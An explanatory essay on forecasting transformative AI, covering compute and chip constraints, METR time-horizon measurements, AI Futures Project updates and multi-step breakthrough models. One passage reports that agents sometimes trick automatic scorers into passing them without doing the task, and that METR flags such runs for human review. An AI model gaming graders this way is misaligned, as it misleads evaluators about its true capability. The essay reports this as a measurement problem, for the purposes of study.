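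The organisation's rough probabilities don't clearly show this decrease. Barring a major pause in AI development, it gives 40% to AI with transformative effects within a few years, 30% to a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first period runs to the end of 2029, the average rate is about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 through 2035. If it runs to the end of 2030, the rates become 11% and 13%, so the later rate is higher. According to the article, these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so neither version is good evidence, and the case for a peak has to rest on the inputs.

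### Money and chips

Spending has contributed most to the growth in training compute. According to 80,000 Hours, spending grew about 2.5x a year, while faster chips and better adaptation of chips to AI each contributed 1.3x. It estimates that a training run with about 1,000 times GPT-4's computing power would cost around $6 billion in 2028, on a cluster costing about $60 billion. If cluster budgets kept growing 2.5x a year, a cluster would cost nearly $1 trillion in 2031 and over $90 trillion in 2036, close to the output of the whole world economy. Spending growth therefore has to slow by the early or middle 2030s, unless AI makes the economy much larger first.

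Money may not be the first limit, because AI companies' revenue is growing fast. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year. It grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x so far in 2026. At a steady 3x a year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, enough to pay for trillion-dollar clusters. But $10 trillion is almost a tenth of world output, and 80,000 Hours thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI. Counting on that revenue to fund the scale-up therefore comes close to assuming that the scale-up succeeds.

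The supply of AI chips is already growing somewhat more slowly than the training-compute trend. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in an October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, after faster growth in 2023. Individual suppliers can grow faster for a while. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, partly because each new chip is more powerful.

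Training compute can outgrow the chip supply for some time if developers use a larger share of the chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in frontier training compute since 2020 at 4.8x a year and attributes about a third of it to longer training runs. Runs much longer than a year appear unlikely, since competitors could start later with newer chips and methods and finish sooner. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 2.8x a year, unless developers build larger clusters faster or spread training over several clusters, as they already have for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

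Chip factories set a harder limit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Production of AI chips could grow faster than chip production as a whole because they were displacing phone chips on TSMC's most advanced production lines. AI chips now take around half of that capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so their share can double only once more. After that, TSMC needs new factories, which require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Drawing on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. With chips also becoming 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would then grow by about 50% a year.

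The 20% figure is the weakest number in this part of the argument, because 80,000 Hours offers it only as a possibility. TSMC has invested just $150 billion over the past five years, and chip manufacturing could attract much more if it were keeping AI companies from trillions of dollars in revenue. But more money wouldn't immediately produce more lithography machines.

### Electricity and construction

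In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Aschenbrenner described the growth of the largest clusters as a straight line on a graph. The GPT-4 cluster used very roughly 10 megawatts, and he projected 100 megawatts for 2024 and a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, for 2026. If that trend continued, a single cluster would need 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The United States has about 1,230 gigawatts of generating capacity, and the 2032 cluster would need most of that capacity.

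National electricity supply is less of a constraint in the short run. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at their current level. It also cites a RAND estimate that AI will need 117 gigawatts by then, about 8% of supply. The country expects to add nearly 160 gigawatts of theoretical capacity between 2024 and 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise the chips' share from 4% to 40%. Developers could pay two or three times the current price for that electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI. But regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay construction of the power plants they would need.

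Construction time limits the growth of computing power even when investors are willing to pay and there are enough chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) begins with investors who don't know whether the next cluster will earn its money back, so they build one, release a product and look at the revenue before deciding whether to build a bigger one. Larger projects take longer to get from the decision to the product, so each round takes longer than the last. Computing power grows 3.2x a year if a tenfold increase takes two years, but only 2.2x a year if it takes three.

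This slowdown is more gradual than one caused by a sudden shortage of lithography machines. Outside events can add to the delays. In April 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the buildout, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf. A war over Taiwan would be far worse, because most of the world's advanced chip factories are there.

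### Training data and researchers

Language models learn from text, and the supply of text is finite. How much a model needs depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. An older rule of thumb was 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that newer designs, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, may work best with 240. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so at that ratio a run of 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, a plausible size for 2026, would need about 400 trillion tokens instead of roughly 115 trillion. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and much of that is junk.

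This limit is less strict than it appears. Developers can repeat the same text up to about five times without much loss, and at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the need for text grows only with the square root of computing power. Developers can also use models to generate data. For example, a model can attempt 100,000 maths problems, software can check the answers, and the correct solutions can be used to train the next model. 80,000 Hours says this method "largely solves the data bottleneck". That seems right for mathematics and coding, but it is much less clear for running a business or choosing a research direction, where nobody can check the answer quickly. If AGI depends mainly on those skills, extra computing power may speed up its arrival less than the trend in effective compute suggests.

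Researchers are scarce too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 by March 2025. If it kept growing at the recent rate of about 1.6x a year, it would have 30,000 in early 2030 and 300,000 around the end of 2034. Not all of these people do research, but companies can't keep multiplying the number of talented AI researchers for long. 80,000 Hours expects workforce growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace human researchers by then. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so the field needs more and more researchers to keep algorithms improving at the same pace.

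Of these inputs, chips give the strongest reason to expect a slowdown near 2030, because AI can take over phone-chip capacity only once and new factories take years to build. Money and researchers allow fast growth to continue somewhat longer. None of the evidence points to 2030 exactly, and 80,000 Hours gives a range of 2028 to 2032 for the decisive period.

### How much would AI progress slow?

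Slower growth in computing power matters only if AI progress depends on that growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the research organisation where Becker works, tracks time horizon mostly with software tasks.

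In their model the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. For A they use the same standard model of research as Davidson, with computing power for experiments, E, in place of researchers:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^γ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and γ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of algorithms, which is proportional to E^γ/A^β. For that growth to hold steady, A^β has to grow exactly as fast as E^γ. Algorithms therefore end up growing at γ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, at rate g, then

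growth of time horizon = ε (1 + γ/β) g

where ε is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute. If ε stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and his colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Each family uses the same algorithms at several sizes. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a straight line on a log scale, with the same slope for each model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. This rose to 95% after they corrected for differences in how efficiently the models split compute between size and data. The trend bent slightly downwards at the top of the range, and two families are a small sample. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

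Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow period. If the slight bend in the line is real, the delays get longer, and AI that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

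This forecast's dates are already outdated. It extends a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but 80,000 Hours reports a doubling every four months since 2024. That acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the model, because chip sales haven't sped up since 2024 and 80,000 Hours credits the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers. Unless growth in the leading companies' research compute sped up by nearly as much, factors other than computing power can change the pace of progress. The proportional rule is still a reasonable default for a severe slowdown, but it could be far off over two or three years.

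### If algorithms keep improving

How far the arrival rate falls depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose growth in computing power slows from 4x a year to 1.5x, as in 80,000 Hours' lithography case. If algorithms still improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 4.5x a year. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as growth in computing power, effective compute grows about 2x a year, the figure in the twelve-order example.

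| Growth in effective compute after 2030 | Arrival rate in 2031 | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 12x (no slowdown) | 14% | 2032 |
| 4.5x (only computing power slows) | 8.5% | 2033 |
| 2x (algorithms slow too) | 3.9% | 2036 |

In the middle case, the arrival rate dips and then climbs back above its 2030 level by 2035. The rate therefore peaks in the late 2020s only if algorithmic progress slows as well.

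There is some direct evidence that slower growth in computing power would reduce algorithmic gains, even if researchers kept having good ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to trace efficiency gains in language models to particular inventions. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains that the study could reconstruct at 2023 levels of computing power. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more computation in larger training runs, so developers would have missed much of the benefit if they had stopped building larger models.

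The 88% depends on extrapolation, though, and other measurements are too imprecise to settle the question. Using the Llama and Llama 2 model families as its reference, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, with uncertainty ranges from no improvement to tenfold. It had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, so it assumed they are. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5x a year has an even wider range, from about 2x to 37x. So nobody has measured today's growth in effective compute precisely, let alone its growth after a slowdown.

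Progress also depends on human researchers, but accounting for them changes the estimated slowdown only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to their model, halving the growth of computing power cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. However, their model excludes the main way the slowdown could be avoided, which is AI systems replacing those researchers and speeding up algorithms on their own.

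### Does every order of magnitude deserve equal odds?

Equal odds for every order of magnitude are a convenient way to express ignorance, and there is no deeper reason to believe in them. To see how much they matter, write the arrival rate as

λ = g × h

where g is the number of orders of magnitude covered per year and h is the chance of success per order, given failure so far. (This is accurate for small rates.) When growth slows, g falls immediately. But h depends on the level of effective compute, which is almost the same just before and just after the slowdown. The rate should therefore fall at that point in about the same proportion as growth, whatever odds you started with, provided they don't jump at exactly that level.

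Suppose you are confident that AGI needs 6 to 8 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 12x a year until 2030 and 2x a year afterwards, it reaches the sixth order in 2036. Your arrival rate is zero until that year, when it jumps to about 15% a year. People who think that today's systems are missing something large should therefore reject a peak in the 2020s, even if they agree with every forecast about chips and power.

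As in Davidson's version with an upper end, each order of magnitude that fails to produce AGI also makes the next one more likely to succeed. In the twelve-order example, the rate therefore slowly rises again after the slowdown and passes its 2030 peak by 2049. If you instead assume a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 12 orders or is impossible, the rate is 9% in 2030 and about 6% in 2049, which seems more sensible.

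Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* lets users try different assumptions. It combines an uncertain compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the cost and availability of computing power to estimate the probability that developers can meet the requirement by each year. With its default settings, which follow historical trends, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. That is much later than "this decade or bust" suggests, even though the method is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's.

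### A late or gentle slowdown

The arrival rate peaks just before growth in computing power slows, whenever that is. If 12x growth lasts until 2034 in the twelve-order example, the rate reaches 24% in that year, and the late 2020s are only the start of the period of high rates. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute scaling was likely to slow soon. More than a year later, chip sales were still growing at about the pace they had kept since 2024. Factory capacity and construction times give better support to forecasts of a slowdown around 2030, but those forecasts could also be a few years early.

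A slowdown could also be gradual. If chip sales grow 2.5x a year, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all computing power, ignoring chips that wear out. If sales then stopped growing, the total would still grow by 60% in the following year, then by 38% and then by 27%. The arrival rate would decline over several years instead of dropping suddenly as it does in the table. 80,000 Hours also expects a gradual decline.

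New methods are another reason to doubt that the rate would fall sharply. If there is a 2% chance each year that a breakthrough produces transformative AI without extra computing power, the rates in the twelve-order example become about 14% in 2030 and 6% in 2031. The fall is still large, but the 2031 rate is about 50% higher than before. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have found a new way to keep progress going every one or two years, and an advance as fundamental as the transformer or deep learning about every ten years. It expects these discoveries to continue as long as computing power and research talent keep growing, so a slowdown in that growth would probably make them rarer.

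Developers would also keep the enormous stock of chips they had already bought, and researchers could keep running experiments on it. A model in which only growth matters therefore can't be quite right, because it implies that if a given level of effective compute hasn't yet produced transformative AI, it never will. If the arrival rate depended on the size of the stock, it would stay at its highest level after growth stopped.

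Suppose computing power stopped growing at a moment when algorithms were improving 3x a year. With β set to 1 for simplicity, Whitfill and colleagues' research equation implies that algorithms would then improve by the same absolute amount each year. Their efficiency would slightly more than double in the first year but rise only about 10% in the tenth, for an improvement of about 12x over the decade. Ten years of research on a fixed stock of chips would thus increase effective compute by about one order of magnitude, which the field now achieves in a year.

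## What measured AI progress says about the rate now

Computing power is only an input to AI. If measurements of what AI systems do follow a steady trend, you can forecast transformative AI without knowing how much computing power it requires. You can choose a score that would count as transformative, extend the trend, and find the year the trend reaches that score. This threshold model would give a single date if the trend and the threshold were known, but both are uncertain, so it gives a spread of dates.

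Most forecasters who do this start from METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. AI agents then try each task, usually six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. In symbols,

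chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

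| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent estimates by up to a fifth. The uncertainty around each value is much larger than the correction. For example, METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

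The horizon's growth rate is clearer than any single value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Most forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months.

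### From a horizon to a date

The number of doublings still to go is

log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

A threshold of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long as 16 hours. That takes about seven doublings, or 2.3 years at four months each. Starting from the evaluation of Mythos Preview in March 2026, the trend reaches that length in the summer of 2028. It reaches one work-month, about 170 hours, after 3.4 doublings, in spring 2027.

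| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.4 | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| One work-year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 6.0 years |

If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 13 months. An error in the doubling time matters more when the threshold is far away. If the threshold is a work-year and the doubling time returns from four months to seven, the date moves back by almost two years.

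Errors in the measured horizons have a fairly small effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data, allowing for error in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifts every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

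The choice of threshold is mostly guesswork. METR's contractors know no more about a task than a new hire would, so a "work-year" in these units is a year of work by someone without prior context. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time. And an AI system that can do year-long software projects hasn't necessarily transformed anything, because it could be bad at nearly everything else.

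### From a date to a yearly rate

A threshold model gives an arrival rate if we assign probabilities to the possible thresholds and add up the probability that the trend covers each year. As in the compute argument, the rate is the number of steps per year multiplied by the chance of success per step, but each step is now a doubling of the time horizon.

If your best guess is that the threshold is seven doublings above 16 hours, with a standard deviation of three doublings, you think there is roughly a two-thirds chance that it lies between 250 and 16,000 hours. The horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year.

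| Year, starting in spring 2026 | Rate if the trend leads to the threshold | Rate if there is a 50% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 6 | over 95% | 2% |

The rate in the middle column keeps rising because each year without transformative AI leaves fewer possible thresholds. The same thing happened in the twelve-order example before growth slowed.

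The last column assumes a 50% chance that long software tasks aren't what matters, in which case the rate is a steady 2% a year. Under this assumption, the overall rate climbs to 25% in the third year, from spring 2028 to spring 2029, and then falls sharply. An arrival driven by the horizon trend should have happened by then, so its absence is strong evidence that long software tasks aren't what matters. The chance of no arrival within six years is still 44%. The same model can therefore produce both a sharp peak in the late 2020s and a lot of probability in later decades, without any slowdown in computing power.

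The inputs in this example are made up, but anyone who gives the trend some chance of being irrelevant will find it hard to avoid a rate that rises and then falls, as it does in the last column.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known threshold forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began drafting it. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

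The group's current model aims first at an "automated coder". This is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how fast METR's time horizon is doubling now.
2. Relate the horizon to effective compute, and project effective compute forward from the growth of computing power and research staff.
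3. Choose the time horizon at which AI would count as an automated coder. This fixes how much effective compute the milestone needs.
4. Allow for AI speeding up research along the way, and for later doublings being easier than earlier ones.
5. Repeat with many different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a distribution of dates.

The distribution has a long tail toward later dates. One reason, the AI Futures Project told a reader, is that it expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years. This applies the previous section's compute argument to a threshold model.

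Forecast dates for full coding automation have moved a lot in a single year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put it three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

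Two of the changed inputs explain most of this. Kokotajlo (2026) reported that he had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By a rough calculation, the faster pace brings the date forward more than the lower threshold does. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Reaching three work-years would take 12.6 more doublings, which is 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one work-year saves only another six months, leaving 44. That puts the date in autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so his date also depends on progress speeding up.

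In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked for ways to avoid depending on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. For example, if uplift is 1.5, three doublings of the extra 0.5 give an uplift of 5. They also tried extrapolating revenue. Together these methods made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

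The November revision was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was around 2030. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes the group's 35–65% range for the probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

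The forecast moved by three years mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The new forecast isn't necessarily wrong, but a shift this large, mainly from one report, shows that the earlier distribution should have been wider.

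### Evidence from other tests

The time horizon is one measurement on one kind of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI finds since 2024. Publicly released models therefore show fast, steady progress and little sign of a recent acceleration.

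METR's estimate for Anthropic uses the same kind of index but includes models that the company hasn't released. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He concedes that one jump at Claude Mythos followed by the usual pace could explain the data from public models alone. The evidence for acceleration depends on a handful of recent points that outsiders can't examine.

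A different test measures models' time horizon when they don't write out their reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who ran it forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra comes close to the maximum score on the tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

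Saturated tests like this one are good evidence that progress has been fast, but they are little help in judging what happens next, because a model near the top of a test can improve a great deal while its score barely changes.

### Too few long tasks

METR has the same problem. Its enlarged set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview is a lower limit, and all longer times in the conversion tables are extrapolated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations aimed at AI research in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR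 added much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the rapid growth up to early 2025, but not the later growth, because the best models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes and kept doubling at least as fast.

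Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Agents sometimes get the automatic scorer to pass them without doing the task, so METR flags suspicious runs and human reviewers decide how to score them. If success declines with task length as gradually as it does for Opus 4.6, decisions that lower an agent's success rate near its horizon from 50% to 40% cut the horizon by about half, which is equivalent to four months of progress.

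### Half the time isn't good enough

Few employers would give a week's work to someone who fails half the time. METR first estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 14.5 hours with 50% reliability, but only tasks of about one hour with 80% reliability. These task lengths are 3.8 doublings apart, so if both double every four months, models will reach 80% reliability on tasks of any given length about 15 months after they reach 50%.

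The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a gap of only two doublings. METR considers the two trends very similar, and this comparison involves just two models and two versions of the task set. But if the gap really is widening, a forecast that depends on reliable AI should use a slower trend.

The 80% figure is uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between equally long tasks changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, equivalent to more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Ord has also abandoned his hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, and now thinks the rate declines as the task goes on. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that decline, because a mixture of easy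 and hard tasks produces the same curve. So there is no secure way to infer the 99% horizon from the 50% results. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Clean tasks and messy work

These measurements cover tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

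The November tests included tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If transformative AI needs this kind of judgment, models could reach any threshold on the coding trend and still not be transformative.

The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google already contradicts the trend. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply, and that at 80% reliability the gap is growing. He is clearly right that the tasks are shorter. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which puts their horizon far below 16 hours.

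The same agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, whereas agents in March had completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. At a fixed level of reliability in that range, task length more than doubled in seven months. Messy work may therefore be several doublings behind clean tasks but improving at a similar speed, which would delay the threshold by a year or two rather than decades.

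### Does each doubling come sooner?

Other critics think the exponential trend is too slow. If long tasks mostly require skills that AI has already learned from shorter ones, later doublings may be easier. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, fourteen take 31 instead of 56, and an infinite number takes only 40.

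The original *AI 2027* timeline model gave weight to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Critics objected in 2025 that this assumption largely determined the forecast, because the starting horizon and the threshold hardly matter with such a curve. The evidence for the curve was also thin. In METR's own comparison, which used models released up to March 2025, an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

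The forecasters have since rebuilt the model, and by August 2026 they listed disagreement over this assumption among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. They still allow for faster-than-exponential growth. The assumption has some basis, since someone who can finish a ten-year project can probably finish a twenty-year one, but a forecaster who uses it should also show the date they would get without it.

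### What falling behind would look like

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it will reach 128 hours in spring 2027 and about 1,000 hours, half a work-year, in spring 2028. If doubling slows to the old seven-month pace, it will reach about 50 hours and then 170 hours on those dates. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of 11, so one model's result in 2027 couldn't show which pace is right. By 2028 the difference should be obvious, provided METR has enough long tasks to measure it.

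*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to companies moving a larger share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and growth should slow because that share can't keep multiplying once it is large. The November results show no such slowdown on tasks that software can check.

*AI 2027* allows a broader comparison because it made many predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. In November the group judged the speedup from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Because progress can be behind a forecast on one measure and ahead on another, anyone testing the forecast has to choose the measure in advance.

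Slower progress would delay the peak in the arrival rate but not remove it. In the earlier example with a 50% chance that the trend never leads to transformative AI, a seven-month doubling time moves the peak from the third year to the fifth, between spring 2030 and spring 2031, and lowers it from 25% to 17%.

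## Why several remaining steps would move arrival to later decades

Forecasters who use time horizons assume that more of the same progress will eventually lead to transformative AI. Many sceptics think that AI still lacks several abilities, each of which needs a separate breakthrough. If they are right, the arrival rate is close to zero today, however fast benchmark scores are rising, and most of the probability falls in later decades.

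Suppose three breakthroughs remain and researchers have to make them in order. Each comes at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it takes five years on average, and the mean wait for all three is 15 years. Transformative AI is still missing after t years if researchers have made fewer than three breakthroughs by then. With k steps at rate λ, the chance of that is

S(t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

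This waiting time follows an Erlang distribution. After four years, the expected number of breakthroughs, λt, is 0.8. The chance of no breakthroughs by then is 45%, of exactly one 36%, and of exactly two 14%, which leaves about 5% for all three. If only one step remained, with the same mean wait of 15 years, the chance of arrival within four years would be 23%.

| Years from now | Arrival rate, three steps | Chance of arrival by then, three steps | Chance of arrival by then, one step |
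|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 8% | 32% | 49% |
| 15 | 11% | 58% | 63% |
| 20 | 12% | 76% | 74% |
| 30 | 14% | 94% | 86% |

The single-step rate stays at 6.7% a year. The three-step rate takes about eight years to reach that level, then keeps climbing towards 20%.

The arrival rate rises even though no step gets easier. Transformative AI can arrive next month only if exactly one step is left, so the arrival rate is the chance of that multiplied by the rate of the last step. After four years without arrival, there is a 15% chance that researchers have finished two of the three steps. The rate of the last step is 20% a year, so the arrival rate is then 3% a year.

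Your arrival rate today is near zero only if you are very confident that at least two steps remain. If you think there is a 70% chance that three steps remain and a 30% chance that only one does, your rate today is 6% a year, and the chance of arrival within four years is 20%, compared with 5% if you were certain that three steps remain.

If researchers can work on all three problems at once rather than one after another, at the same rate for each, the mean wait falls from 15 years to about nine and the chance of finishing within four years rises to 17%. AI companies do work on many problems at once, but some breakthroughs may have to come before others can be attempted.

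But the biggest uncertainty is what counts as a step. If AI needs three advances as fundamental as deep learning, at 80,000 Hours' pace of one every ten years, the chance of getting them all within four years is 0.8%. The chance rises to 50% if the three advances are smaller and come at a pace of one every 18 months. So we can't infer much about dates from a list of missing abilities unless we also know how hard each one is.

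### Erdil's case for slow automation

Erdil, who had the latest median in the 2023 debate, reaches a late date without counting breakthroughs. In April 2025, he gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten years (Erdil 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*). In 2023, his median for almost the same threshold was 40 years.

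These numbers imply a fairly steady rate of about 3.5% a year for two decades. A three-step model with the same median would give only a 15% chance of arrival within ten years. Erdil therefore puts most of the probability in later decades without claiming that the rate is near zero now.

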